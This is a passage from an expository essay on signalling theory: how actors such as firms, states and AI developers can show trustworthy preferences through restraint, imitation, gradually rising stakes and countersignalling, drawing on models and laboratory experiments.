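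4*q* − 1.5(1 − *q*) ≥ 3.5*q* + 1(1 − *q*)

so *q* must be at least 5/6. That is far more than the one in a thousand in the chain-store example. There, competitors stayed out because an ordinary store would also fight, but here the second player has to face a final round in which every unconcerned opponent will defect.

The concerned type can't prove itself by cooperating in the first round, because the unconcerned type can do the same. If *q* is at least 5/6, the second player cooperates in the first round and the unconcerned type copies the concerned one, as above. If *q* is lower, the second player defects in the first round, so the concerned type would have to cooperate and be exploited. It would get −1.5 and then 4, a total of 2.5, which is better than the 2 it would get from defecting in both rounds. But the unconcerned type could also cooperate, and would get 0 and then 5. Like Patell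 and Guest's aggressive state, it gains more from being trusted than the type that deserves trust.

The two types could separate only if the unconcerned type found being exploited more painful than the concerned type did. In the example, the unconcerned type's envy and guilt would have to add up to at least 0.6. Its guilt is below 0.2 by definition, so its envy would have to be above 0.4, while the concerned type is willing to be exploited only if its own envy is at most 0.4. Duffy and Muñoz-García rule out this combination by assuming that people who feel more guilt also feel more envy, as a study of a representative Dutch sample had found. The impossibility result depends on this assumption, and they acknowledge that separation could return if the concerned type were less envious than the unconcerned type. An earlier draft, *Signaling Concerns about Fairness* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2010),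 had reported a separating equilibrium as well as the one with imitation.

The equilibrium with imitation passes the Intuitive Criterion. Only an unconcerned player could hope to gain by defecting in the first round, so observers are right to attribute a first-round defection to that type.

Imitation can even benefit the partner who is eventually betrayed. If an unconcerned player's type were known, both players would get 1 in each round, for a total of 2 each. When the type is hidden, the partner gets 4 in the first round and −1.5 in the second, for a total of 2.5. Duffy and Muñoz-García show that the partner benefits as long as it is not too envious, which in the example means envy of at most 0.4.

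Imitation also depends on patience. If the players weight the second round by *d* relative to the first, a completely guiltless player will imitate only if 4 + 5*d* is at least 5 + *d*, so *d* must be at least 1/4. If *d* is 0.2 and *q* is above 5/6, the unconcerned type defects at once and the concerned type cooperates, so the first round reveals each player's type. This contradicts an appendix to the 2013 version, which claims that the types cannot separate even with discounting.

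### Who moves first

If the players instead move one after the other in each round, with the second mover's guilt hidden, the unconcerned second mover still cooperates in the first round and defects in the last. But the first mover now knows that either type will respond to defection by defecting, so defection is worth exactly 1. Cooperating in the final round is worth the risk if 4*q* − 1.5(1 − *q*) is at least 1. This lowers the required probability from 5/6 to 5/11.

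The comparison reverses if the uninformed player feels very strong guilt, above 0.8 in the example. In the simultaneous game, such a player is more willing to cooperate because it would feel guilty about defecting against someone who cooperated. When it moves first, it can defect without that guilt, because its opponent will defect in response.

If the player with the hidden preferences moves first, both types cooperate in both rounds. The other player will copy the first player's move, so the unconcerned type gets 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Because both types act the same way, the other player never learns which type it has met. Restraint in a final round therefore reveals an actor's preferences only if the actor could have profited by defecting.

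### Why trust grows by attrition

In these games an act lasts for a whole round, but many real actors can change course at any time, which makes a single act even less convincing. If one day's delay were enough to prove that a developer was averse to causing an accident, an unconcerned developer would also wait a day, gain the same trust and release its system the next morning. It would lose little by waiting, so observers could not use the delay to tell the two kinds of developer apart.

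Starkov (2022), in *Only Time Will Tell*, finds that when an actor cannot commit to a course of action, its acts can show that it is a bad type but cannot prove that it is a good one. At each moment the worst type is indifferent between continuing to imitate and doing what it likes best, and some actors of that type stop imitating. The remaining actors look a little better each time, because fewer of them are the worst type.

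In the first example, ten of the thirty developers are averse to accidents and twenty are unconcerned. Suppose all thirty start by delaying, and each month a fifth of the remaining unconcerned developers stop. After six months about five of the twenty are still delaying, so a developer that is still waiting is averse with probability 0.66. This probability rises to 0.88 after a year and 0.99 after two years, but it never reaches 1.

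The rate at which imitators drop out depends on their incentives. While some are leaving, imitators must value another period of restraint, with the trust it brings, exactly as much as a period of doing as they please without that trust. If rising trust brings larger rewards, restraint must also become more burdensome, or imitators stop leaving and observers stop learning. Starkov does not claim that informative equilibria always exist, and Jeroen Swinkels had already shown that all types must behave alike in one version of the job market model.

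Starkov's main example is Apple's defence in its dispute with Epic Games. Apple argued that its App Store could not be a monopoly because it had never raised its commission. It had also lowered the rate for some smaller developers, but the judge suspected it did so in response to investigations and lawsuits. In Starkov's model, a firm with market power has a reason to keep its price low while a regulator is watching. One price cut therefore doesn't prove that a firm faces competition, but a price that stays low for years can be suggestive evidence of it.

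The result requires that an actor does better when observers think better of it, that its type never changes, and that it can reconsider at arbitrarily short intervals. Observers must also never return to a type they have ruled out. With more than two types, Starkov adds a single-crossing condition on an actor's whole stream of payoffs, which is harder to check than the usual condition on one choice. He also ignores differences in behaviour that don't affect any type's payoff, since these are only cheap talk.

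With three or more types, early restraint can expose only the worst type. If some developers are unconcerned about accidents, some moderately averse and some very averse, years of restraint can nearly rule out that a developer is unconcerned but cannot show whether it is moderately or very averse. This limitation does not appear in models with only two types. It can also disappear if types form a continuous range, because the least averse remaining types can then drop out in each period.

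### When proof expires

Roddie (2008), in *Repeated Signalling and Reputation*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In his model, different types act differently in every period, and each does only as much as it must to stop lower types from copying it. Observers therefore learn the actor's current type in each period.

The difference arises mainly because Roddie allows preferences to change. Any type may turn into any other between periods, though it usually stays the same. If an actor proved itself last month but fails to do so this month, observers conclude that it has changed. Starkov's observers could not draw that conclusion, because they never reconsider a type they have excluded.

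Suppose a month of trust is worth 10 to either type, and each unit of restraint loses the averse type 1 and the unconcerned type 2. If trust lasts only a month, five units are enough to separate them, because the unconcerned type would lose 10, the full value of the trust, while the averse type would lose only 5. Both face the same choice the next month. If one month of restraint earned a year of trust, that trust would be worth 120, and the unconcerned type would gladly give up 10 to get it. Separation would then take sixty units at once, and an actor that can reverse course the next day can't commit to that.

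The chance of change can be very small. Roddie's main results concern the limit in which it approaches zero, but observers must be prepared to believe that a change has occurred. His model also requires a continuous range of actions, the single-crossing condition, and a refinement that restricts what observers may believe after unexpected acts. In a long game with patient actors, the lowest type takes the action it prefers in the short run. Other types take the action they would most like to be able to commit to, provided it is demanding enough to deter the lowest type from copying them.

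In Patell and Guest's model, the possibility that a government will turn aggressive makes reassurance harder, because its rival can no longer respond once that happens. In Roddie's model, observers can respond in the next period, so the same possibility gives an actor a reason to keep proving itself. Roddie's model seems more suitable for a developer whose management and investors change, and whose rivals can reconsider every few months. Starkov's model is a better fit for a developer that has stable preferences or has to be trusted only once.

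### When every type is tempted

In Kreps and Wilson's model, imitators copy a type that never wants to give in. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) has no such type. A patient seller meets an endless series of buyers, each of whom buys at most once and can see how the seller behaved before. If a buyer trusts the seller, the seller earns 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is the cost of effort. Every possible seller has a positive θ, so all would gain in the short run by betraying the buyer. Only the seller knows its own θ.

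Buyers will trust the seller if the probability of high effort is at least γ, which depends on what they stand to gain and lose. A seller that could bind itself in advance would promise high effort with exactly that probability and earn 1 − γθ. Without such a promise, the most that a very patient seller can earn is

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁)

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers think possible. The probability they give to that cost does not matter.

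Suppose γ is one half and the seller's cost is 0.6. If buyers knew this cost, the seller could earn at most 0.4. If they think the cost might be as low as 0.4, the seller can earn up to 0.525, and if they think it might be as low as 0.2, up to 0.62. A strongly tempted seller benefits from buyers' belief that some sellers are hardly tempted. The least tempted type gains nothing from being confused with the others, because it can earn at most 1 − θ₁ whether or not buyers know its cost.

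To get these higher payoffs, a strongly tempted seller must sometimes betray buyers and still keep some of its reputation. This is possible because, in the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the least tempted seller sometimes puts in low effort while buyers are still learning. So one lapse doesn't expose a seller, though it would in Kreps and Wilson's game. During this phase, a seller's reputation depends only on how many times it has put in high and low effort.

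In the equilibria that are best for the seller, every type except the most tempted exerts high effort at least a fraction γ of the time in the long run, and every type except the least tempted does so at most a fraction γ of the time. With two types and γ at one half, a seller that has exerted high effort 80% of the time over a very long record is probably the less tempted type. In other equilibria, buyers never trust any seller, so the record would be empty.

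### What an observer can conclude

A single early act of restraint may be better evidence of an actor's patience than of its preferences. With ten partners ahead, both types of developer keep the first agreement, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A developer that exploited its first partner would show that it was unconcerned and that it had either made a mistake or given little weight to the future. Early restraint is better evidence of preferences when the observer has independent reason to think an unconcerned actor would have been impatient, for example because it was about to run out of money.

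Repeating the act does not necessarily strengthen the evidence. An unconcerned developer that is protecting a reputation delays three times for the same reason, so after three delays the correct probability of aversion could still be 1/3, the same as before the first. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 from the first example for each delay would raise the probability to 93%, but that calculation assumes that an unconcerned developer makes each decision independently. A long record becomes informative when some unconcerned actors would have abandoned restraint by now, either because the reward for continuing has shrunk or because the temptation has grown, as it does when the stakes rise. An observer can look for evidence of this in how many comparable actors have already abandoned restraint.

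Restraint in the last round is the most informative, and in the game with ten partners it is conclusive, but only if the actor knows that the round is the last and could have profited from behaving otherwise. The first condition is hard to meet in practice. A round is not really the last if other firms or governments will use the actor's behaviour in it to decide how to treat the actor afterwards, because the actor still has a reputation to protect.

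## How large should the first act of restraint be?

In the game with ten partners, every encounter had the same stakes, but people starting a relationship can often choose how much to risk at first. A larger first act of restraint is harder for an insincere actor to copy, but a sincere actor risks losing more by making it.

The trade-off appears in a prisoner's dilemma played twice. For each unit of stakes, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. The stakes of the two rounds, *s*₁ and *s*₂, add up to 1. One player, the unconcerned one, cares only about these payoffs. Its partner is so averse to exploiting a cooperator that it values doing so no more than mutual defection. The partner cooperates in the first round, and cooperates in the second only if the unconcerned player cooperated in the first.

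The unconcerned player will betray its partner in the last round if it has not done so already. Cooperating first brings it 3*s*₁ + 5*s*₂, while defecting at once brings 5*s*₁ + *s*₂. It therefore imitates restraint when

2*s*₁ ≤ 4*s*₂

which means when *s*₁ is at most 2/3. The first round has to carry more than two thirds of the total stakes before it exposes an unconcerned player.

| Stakes in round one | What the unconcerned player does | What its partner gets |
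|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits, then defects | 0.3 |
| 1/3 | Waits, then defects | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | Waits, then defects | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | Defects at once | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | Defects at once | 0.1 |

The partner could have had 1 by defecting in both rounds. If 0.7 is at stake in the first round and the partner is betrayed then, it gets nothing from that round, defends itself in the second and ends up 0.7 worse off. If only 0.1 is at stake in the first round, the partner still loses 0.7, because the betrayal comes in the second round, when nearly everything is at stake. The partner learns nothing from a tiny first gesture, which only postpones the danger.

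When the first stake is between 1/3 and 2/3, the partner still does better than if it had defected throughout. The same was true of the betrayed partner in Duffy and Muñoz-García's game. As the first stake crosses 2/3, the partner's payoff drops from 2 to 1/3. It loses that much by learning the other player's type a round earlier, and in a two-round game this knowledge protects only the remaining third of the stakes.

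### A gesture that only trustworthy states will risk

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks when two rival states that are trustworthy but mutually suspicious can reassure each other with costly signals. His central condition is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A gesture can then be large enough that an untrustworthy state won't make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state will.

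The two-round game can show how wide that range is. Suppose now that neither player knows the other's type, that they move at the same time, and that each gives probability *q* to the other being averse to exploiting a cooperator. If unconcerned players defect at once, an averse player that cooperates first gets 3 from another averse player and only *s*₂ from an unconcerned one. It can always get 1 by defecting, so it will take the risk if 3*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*₂ is at least 1. An unconcerned player that cooperates first gives up 2*s*₁ against an averse partner and *s*₁ against an unconcerned one, in return for an extra 4*s*₂ if the partner is averse. Rearranging gives two limits:

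averse player willing to cooperate first: *s*₁ ≤ 2*q*/(1 − *q*)

unconcerned player unwilling to imitate: *s*₁ ≥ 4*q*/(1 + 5*q*)

When *q* is 20%, the first round must carry between 40% and 50% of the stakes. This split makes cooperation possible, whereas with a single round for all the stakes, an averse player would cooperate only if *q* was at least 1/3.

The range can also be empty. When *q* is below 1/7, any gesture large enough to deter an unconcerned player from imitating it is too dangerous for an averse one. The range also disappears if betrayal in the second round becomes tempting enough. If exploiting a trusting partner then were worth 9 per unit instead of 5, and *q* were 20%, an unconcerned player would imitate any first gesture up to 57% of the stakes, while an averse player would still risk only 50%. Kydd's condition would then fail, as it does in Patell and Guest's model.

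International relations scholars disagree about how often such a gesture exists. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about one another, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Their critics think a suitable gesture is always available. Yoder and Haynes (2020) noted how little empirical work there was on the question. They tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it.

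### How fast should the stakes rise?

If *q* is only 10%, no first gesture in the two-round game will separate the types, but adding a third round helps. If the stakes are 1/8 in the first round and 7/16 in each of the other two, there is an equilibrium in which averse players cooperate from the start, while a third of unconcerned players cooperate in the first round and the rest defect. Two players who have both cooperated raise their estimates of each other from 10% to 25%. At 25%, half of the remaining stakes is enough to separate the types, so the unconcerned players who cooperated in the first round all defect in the second. Averse players who have identified each other can then cooperate safely in the third.

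In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and a second article in 2002, Watson studied long partnerships in which the stakes can change continuously. He showed that two partners who are both capable of lasting cooperation can achieve it if they start small enough, however unlikely each thought this at first.

The speed of the increase matters as much as the starting point. Suppose that, per unit of stakes, cooperation brings each partner 1 a month, and an unconcerned partner can betray the other for a single gain of 6, which ends the relationship. Each month counts for 80% as much as the one before. If the stakes never change, cooperating forever is worth only 5, so the unconcerned partner betrays immediately. If it waits a month, it gets 1 now plus a betrayal worth 4.8 today times the growth factor of the stakes. Waiting is therefore better if the stakes grow by more than about 4% a month.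 With slower growth, the unconcerned partner betrays at the beginning, when there is little to lose. Faster growth delays the betrayal until it does more damage. A cautious partner may therefore want to raise the stakes slowly, but two sincere partners then wait longer for the full benefit of working together.

The partners need not wait as long if each of them might be unconcerned. Suppose an unconcerned partner thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will betray it this month, which would leave it with a loss of 6 per unit, and that neither gains anything if both betray at once. It then has a reason to betray first, and waiting is worthwhile only if the stakes will grow by more than 35% in the month. In Watson's model, too, the stakes rise and the types separate faster when both sides are uncertain than when only one is.

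Partners who set the stakes together can also agree to change the schedule. After a few months without a betrayal, they may want to go straight to full cooperation, but an unconcerned partner that expects this will wait until then to betray. Watson therefore imposes a strong condition on renegotiation, and this condition selects a single equilibrium, in which the partners start small.

Arms control, for example, usually proceeds in phases. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, countries rarely agree to huge reductions quickly, because a country that complied while the other cheated would face disaster. The abstract suggests that low initial stakes can induce a party with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation to cheat early. By the arithmetic above, this works only if the later phases are not so large, or so close, that the party prefers to wait and cheat then.

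### Moving the stakes between two rounds

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested how the division of stakes affects people with a hidden taste for cooperation. In their model, a person's type is a threshold. The person prefers to cooperate when the probability that the other player will cooperate is above that threshold. People with a threshold below 0 always want to cooperate in a single game, and people with a threshold above 1 never do. Those in between are conditional cooperators.

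In one numerical example, a quarter of people always want to cooperate, a quarter never do, and the thresholds of the remaining half are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If all the stakes are in the first round, half of the players cooperate in it. As stakes move to the second round, encouraging the other player becomes more valuable, and first-round cooperation rises. It reaches 75%, which includes every conditional cooperator, when the second round carries two thirds of the total stakes. If the second round carries more than that, some of the people who never want to cooperate do so in the first round in order to defect in the second. Total payoffs are highest at two thirds, when the second round's stakes are twice those of the first.

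In the experiment, 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin each played 20 two-round games, with a different partner every time, for a total of 1,100 games. In each round, a player could either pull a number of points towards themselves or push three times as many to their partner. A computer randomly divided 10 points of "pull" between the two rounds, and a pair's joint payoff could range from 20 to 60.

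| Share of stakes in round two | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round two | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | No stakes | 25.4 |
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 80% | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 100% | No stakes | 10% | 24.2 |

The best division had 60% of the stakes in the second round, and a curve fitted to all the games had its maximum at 65%. The students cooperated less as they gained experience, in 34% of choices over the whole experiment but only 26% in the last ten games. The best division hardly changed, with 68% of the stakes in the second round for those last ten games.

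First-round cooperation rose fairly steadily as the stakes changed. In a model with only two types of player, one purely selfish and the other playing tit-for-tat, cooperation would jump at the single point where all the selfish players switched from defecting immediately to waiting. The steady rise better fits a population with many degrees of willingness to cooperate.

Some of the rise occurs simply because people are more generous when they give up little by it. The model leaves this effect out, but it appears in the second round, where 38% of students cooperated when only a tenth of the total stakes remained, even though no later round followed. Comparing rounds with equal stakes removes this effect. With 40% of the total at stake, 55% of students cooperated if the round came first and 22% if it came second. The prospect of a later round therefore greatly increased cooperation on its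 own.

In a later version of the experiment, the players divided the stakes themselves. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) found that players learned to choose the small start that maximised payoffs, and that this division helped them more when they chose it than when the experimenters imposed it.

### More cooperation, less information

The division of stakes that produced the highest payoffs did not reveal the most about the players. In Andreoni and Samuelson's numerical example, a player who cooperates when all the stakes are in the first round has a one in two chance of being someone who always wants to cooperate. When two thirds of the stakes are in the second round, the chance falls to one in three, because more conditional cooperators join in.

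The experiment included 894 games with stakes in both rounds. Both players cooperated in the first round of 232 of these games, but both cooperated again in only 26 of the 232, and both defected in 127. Across all 894 games, students who cooperated in the first round cooperated in the second 23% of the time, compared with 17% for those who defected first. This gap understates how well a first move predicted the second in any one game, because second-round cooperation was most common when the second-round stakes were tiny, and few people cooperated first in those games. Even so, a cooperative first move was weak evidence of what the same person would do next.

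The two-round game shows why a pair can gain from a first round that reveals nothing about their preferences. Suppose half of all players are averse to exploiting a cooperator, the other half are unconcerned, and the first round carries either 0.4 or 0.6 of the stakes.

| | First round carries 0.4 | First round carries 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who cooperates in round one | Everyone | Averse players only |
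| Estimate after seeing cooperation | 50% | 100% |
| Average payoff of an averse player | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Average payoff of an unconcerned player | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The larger first round reveals which players are averse and which are unconcerned, because it gives the unconcerned players a reason to defect immediately. With the smaller first round, everyone cooperates once, and even the averse players are better off on average.

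The best size for the first stage therefore depends on its purpose. Two firms that want to get the most from a joint project should keep the first stage small enough that even an unconcerned firm would behave well in it. A government that wants to know what kind of rival it faces before giving up a weapon needs a first stage large enough that an unconcerned rival would refuse. If the rival knows that the concession will follow, the first stage has to be larger still, because the concession adds to the reward for imitation.

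### When a small start is too cautious

Andreoni and Samuelson kept the total stakes fixed, so they added to the second round whatever they took out of the first. In many relationships, stakes given up early are not added back later. For example, a bank that makes a small loan this year instead of a large one does not recover the lost business.

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, studied this situation in a game with no fixed end. In each period a sender chooses no trust or a low, medium or high level of trust, and a receiver then either returns the trust or defaults. Some receivers always return it. The others will default eventually, and the sender does not know which kind it has met. The payoffs in the baseline version were:

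| Level of trust | Sender and receiver, if returned | Sender and receiver, after default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 and 15 | 24 and 15 |
| Low | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 |
| Medium | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 |
| High | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 |

If the receiver defaults, the sender loses only 4 points at low trust but 24 at high trust, compared with not trusting at all. In every equilibrium of the games tested, the sender starts low and raises the level as long as the receiver returns its trust. But with a reliable receiver, a period of low trust produces 54 points in total, while a period of high trust would produce 98.

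To test whether the gradual approach is worth this loss, Kartal and colleagues compared each game with a version in which the sender could choose only high trust or none. If reliable receivers are rare, the sender in the restricted version trusts no one, so both sides do better when small steps are available. If reliable receivers are common enough, the sender in the restricted version trusts fully from the beginning. Small steps still protect the sender in this case, but they reduce the receiver's earnings and, for some probabilities that a receiver is reliable, the two players' combined earnings.

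The experiments had four such pairs of games, and gradual trust raised joint payoffs in only one of them. In that pair, the sender earned relatively little from successful trust, and some receivers were computers that always defaulted, so many senders in the restricted game refused to trust. In the other three pairs, most senders were willing to risk full trust, and the option of starting small either made no difference to joint payoffs or reduced them.

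These results are consistent with the finding that students did best with a smaller first round, because that smaller round came with a larger second one. But they conflict with the common view that a gradual start is the best way to build trust under uncertainty. Kartal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on employers and workers, by Brown and others, in which successful relationships had high wages and high effort from the beginning.

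They suggest that microcredit lenders, who typically start with very small loans and increase them after each repayment, should test different schedules. The first loans may be too small to help the borrower. A lender that cares about borrowers as well as repayment might do better with larger first loans if enough applicants are likely to repay them.

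## Why can the most averse actors be harder to recognise than moderately averse ones?

A first act of restraint can be large enough to keep unconcerned actors from copying it and still reveal little about how averse the others are. The most averse actors should be the easiest to recognise when the single-crossing condition holds. More averse types then hold back at least as much as less averse ones, so observers can infer that the developer that delays longest fears accidents most.

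Observers can misjudge the most averse actor in two ways. They may see that it is averse but be unable to tell it from a moderately averse one, or they may take it for an unconcerned actor while recognising the moderately averse one correctly. The second mistake is usually worse. A rival that slightly underestimates a developer's fear of accidents may still wait for it, but a rival that thinks the developer is unconcerned will probably race.

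Signalling theory does not imply either mistake in general. Types that hold back "at least as much" as others may hold back exactly as much, which is enough for the first mistake. The second requires something more, such as another dislike that works against restraint or a separate source of information about the actor.

### When restraint reaches its limit

Suppose developers are mildly, moderately or very averse to causing an accident. Any developer gains 1, 2 or 3 from being seen as mildly, moderately or very averse, and each month of delay lowers the three types' payoffs by 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. If developers can delay as long as they like, the types can separate by waiting zero, one and three months. The very averse developer has to wait three months because a moderately averse one would gain by copying any shorter delay.

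*Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel, 1990) identifies a class of signalling games in which only one outcome survives a test stricter than the Intuitive Criterion. In this example, such a test selects the outcome in which all three types separate.

Now suppose that delaying more than two months is useless, because a rival will have released an equivalent system by then. Let 35% of developers be mildly averse, 20% moderately averse and 45% very averse. If the moderately and very averse developers both wait two months, observers value them at 2.69 on average. The moderately averse developer then gets 2.69 − 1 = 1.69, which is better than the 1.5 it would get by waiting one month and being recognised. The mildly averse developer still releases at once, since it would lose 2 by waiting and gain only 1.69. Observers who see a two-month delay can therefore rule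 out mild aversion, but the odds of moderate to strong aversion remain 20 to 45.

In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) make the same point about pupils. If straight A's are the best result available and average pupils are willing to work for them, the best pupils cannot stand out by getting higher grades. In *Selecting a pooling equilibrium in a signaling game with a bounded set*, Ropero finds that a limited range of signals, or a low enough cost of signalling, produces several pooling equilibria. If the single-crossing condition is also relaxed, the usual restrictions on observers' beliefs cannot eliminate any of them.

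The limit also affects an observer who simply counts how often actors hold back. Suppose a developer whose aversion exceeds its temptation by θ holds back with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ))

This is the logistic curve, which statisticians often fit to yes-or-no choices. Each observed choice adds *p*(1 − *p*), its Fisher information, to the precision of an estimate of θ. This is 0.25 for a developer that holds back half the time and about 0.02 for one that holds back 98% of the time, so the observer needs about thirteen times as many choices to estimate the second developer's aversion equally well. Over twenty decisions, one extra unit of aversion raises the expected number of restrained choices from 10 to 14.6 for the first developer, but only from 19.6 to 19.9 for the second.

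When a developer almost always holds back, observers can still easily tell that it is averse, even though it is hard to tell how averse. If unconcerned developers hold back 30% of the time, a single delay is 3.3 times as likely from a developer that holds back 98% of the time as from an unconcerned one. For a developer that holds back half the time, the ratio is only 1.7.

### Sharing a delay by choice

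A very averse developer may also choose not to distinguish itself even when it could. With no limit on delays, it gets 3 − 1 = 2 by waiting three months and being recognised. If it and the moderately averse developer both wait 1.69 months, just long enough to deter the mildly averse one, observers cannot tell the two apart, but both are better off. The very averse developer gets 2.13 instead of 2, and the moderately averse one gets 1.85 instead of 1.5.

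These figures come from Zeng's (2025) *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, in an example about workers' education. Zeng gives the shared signal as 1.1, but the payoffs are consistent only with 1.69, and at 1.1 the lowest type would copy the other two.

Whether to expect this outcome depends on how observers interpret acts they did not expect. Under a common test called D1, observers attribute such an act to the type that would gain from it under the widest range of responses, and this selects full separation. Zeng builds on Joseph Stiglitz's objection that tests of this kind let the best type prove itself with an unexpected act without changing observers' opinion of everyone else. But once the best type has left the group, observers should think less of those who remain. The others then have a reason to do the same thing, so the act no longer identifies the best type.

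Zeng's criterion instead compares whole equilibria, and in games like Spence's it selects the one with the highest payoff for the highest type. In the example, the closest alternative is for every developer to release immediately, which is worth 2.1 to each of them. The moderately averse developer would prefer this to the shared delay. But if the very averse developers wait 1.69 months, observers will value those that release immediately at only 1.36, so the moderately averse developer does better by waiting too.

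With these numbers, very averse developers prefer choosing the same delay as less averse ones to proving their stronger aversion, whenever they make up at least half of the developers that choose that delay. Strong aversion would then be easiest to recognise where it is rare. This prediction depends entirely on Zeng's way of choosing among equilibria, since D1 predicts separation with the same numbers.

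### Disliking inequality in both directions

The very averse developer still looks averse in these examples. But an actor can look unconcerned if it has both a dislike that favours restraint and another that works against it. The Fehr–Schmidt utility function, which Duffy and Muñoz-García used for their players, includes both. It deducts β for each point a player is ahead and α for each point it is behind. According to *Distribution*, a chapter of an online textbook on behavioural economics, α is typically larger because people mind having less than others more than they mind having more.

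Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma once, moving at the same time. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. For a player with β = 0.6, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. That is less than 3, so this player would cooperate with a partner it was sure of. Being exploited, however, is worth −5α. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the player cooperates when

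3*p* − 5α(1 − *p*) > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to

*p*/(1 − *p*) > 1 + 5α

A player with α = 1 cooperates only if the odds that the partner will cooperate are better than 6 to 1, so *p* must exceed 6/7, or about 86%. With α = 4, the odds must be better than 21 to 1, so *p* must exceed 21/22, or about 95%. If both players think their partner is 90% likely to cooperate, the moderately averse one (α = 1) cooperates, while the more averse one (α = 4) defects, as a selfish player would.

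That belief of 90% can also be correct in equilibrium. Suppose 90% of people are moderately averse (α = 1), 5% are strongly averse (α = 4), and 5% are selfish. If only the moderately averse cooperate, everyone faces a 90% chance of meeting a cooperator, and nobody wants to behave differently. Even if all the strongly averse people cooperated too, the chance would rise only to 95%, which is still slightly too low for them to want to cooperate.

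An observer who sees someone cooperate in this population knows that the person is moderately averse. After a defection, the observer must consider the strongly averse and the selfish equally likely. The probability that the person is selfish has therefore risen from 5% to 50%, and half the time this suspicion falls on someone who hates inequality more than almost anyone. (There is also an equilibrium in which everybody defects, and then nobody's choice reveals anything.)

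A stronger dislike of being ahead only partly makes up for this. If β rises to 1, where a person gets no benefit from a larger lead, a player with α = 4 needs an 87.5% chance that the partner will cooperate. This player would cooperate at 90%, but still needs slightly more assurance than the one with α = 1 and β = 0.6.

So it matters whether a dislike of exploiting others goes together with a dislike of being exploited. Duffy and Muñoz-García assumed that it does, based on a Dutch sample. If they are right, many of the people who would feel worst about exploiting a partner are also among the least willing to risk being exploited. A dislike of risk can be just as ambiguous, because restraint is the riskier choice in some situations and the safer one in others.

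### Leaving out the gesture

Observers usually know something about an actor besides its restraint. This can give the best types a reason to countersignal, which is Feltovich and colleagues' term for skipping a gesture that middling types make.

In their simplest example, a job applicant decides whether to mention good school grades. Applicants have productivity 400, 700 or 900, and the bottom and top groups are equally common. The middle and top groups have good grades and can mention them without effort or risk, but the bottom group would have to lie and might get caught. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises the top group, never praises the bottom group, and praises the middle group half the time.

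Suppose the employer expects only middling applicants to mention their grades. A middling applicant who mentions them receives 700. One who keeps quiet receives 900 after a good recommendation and 400 after a bad one, or 650 on average, so mentioning the grades is better. The best applicants are certain of a good recommendation, so they receive 900 by keeping quiet but only 700 by mentioning their grades. The worst applicants also keep quiet as long as lying would cost them at least 300. An employer who knew only whether applicants had mentioned their grades therefore couldn't tell the best from the worst.

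This depends on the recommendation. Without it, applicants who stayed silent would all get 650, so the best ones would mention their grades to get 700. In the standard model, a signal that is worthwhile for a middling type is always worthwhile for the best type too. Other information changes this by making silence safer for the best type than for the middling one.

The applicant must also be unsure what the employer has heard. If both had already read the recommendation, the employer would start with a different prior and the standard results would apply. The recommendation also can't be too unreliable. If it is wrong a quarter of the time for the best and worst applicants, the best still expect 712.5 from keeping quiet. Once it is wrong more than about 28% of the time, the best applicants do better by mentioning their grades.

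Feltovich and colleagues prove that a countersignalling equilibrium exists if the other information makes it easy to tell the best types from the worst but hard to tell the middling types from the worst. They also prove that the ordinary equilibrium, in which better types send larger signals, always exists when signals have no upper limit, so countersignalling is not inevitable in that case. In one of their examples with a continuous range of types, the bottom 52% and the top 4% send no signal, and everyone in between sends one. An observer with no other information would give someone who sent no signal only a 7% chance of belonging to the top group.

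By the same logic, a developer with a long record of cancelling risky releases might not bother to sign a voluntary safety pledge that a less established firm would sign eagerly. This argument is weaker for restraint that the actor wants for its own sake than for pledges, certificates and announcements. In the example, the best applicants would still keep quiet about their grades if mentioning them brought a benefit of up to 200, but would mention them if the benefit were larger. Similarly, a developer that is very afraid of an accident gets a large benefit from delaying, so it will delay even if this makes it look only moderately averse.

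In 1995, Feltovich and colleagues tested whether people can learn to countersignal, using mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, four players had high skill, eight medium and four low. Each player chose a good or a bad grade and then received a test score. A good grade gave highly skilled players a bonus of 25 but cost medium players 25 and low players 350. A computer paid each player the average productivity of everyone with the same grade and score. In one version of the test, everyone had an even chance of passing. In the other, highly skilled players always passed, low ones always failed, and medium ones passed half the time.

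| Players choosing a good grade | High skill | Medium skill | Low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative test, prediction | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Uninformative test, last three rounds | 95% | 95% | 23% |
| Informative test, prediction | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Informative test, last three rounds | 56% | 75% | 4% |

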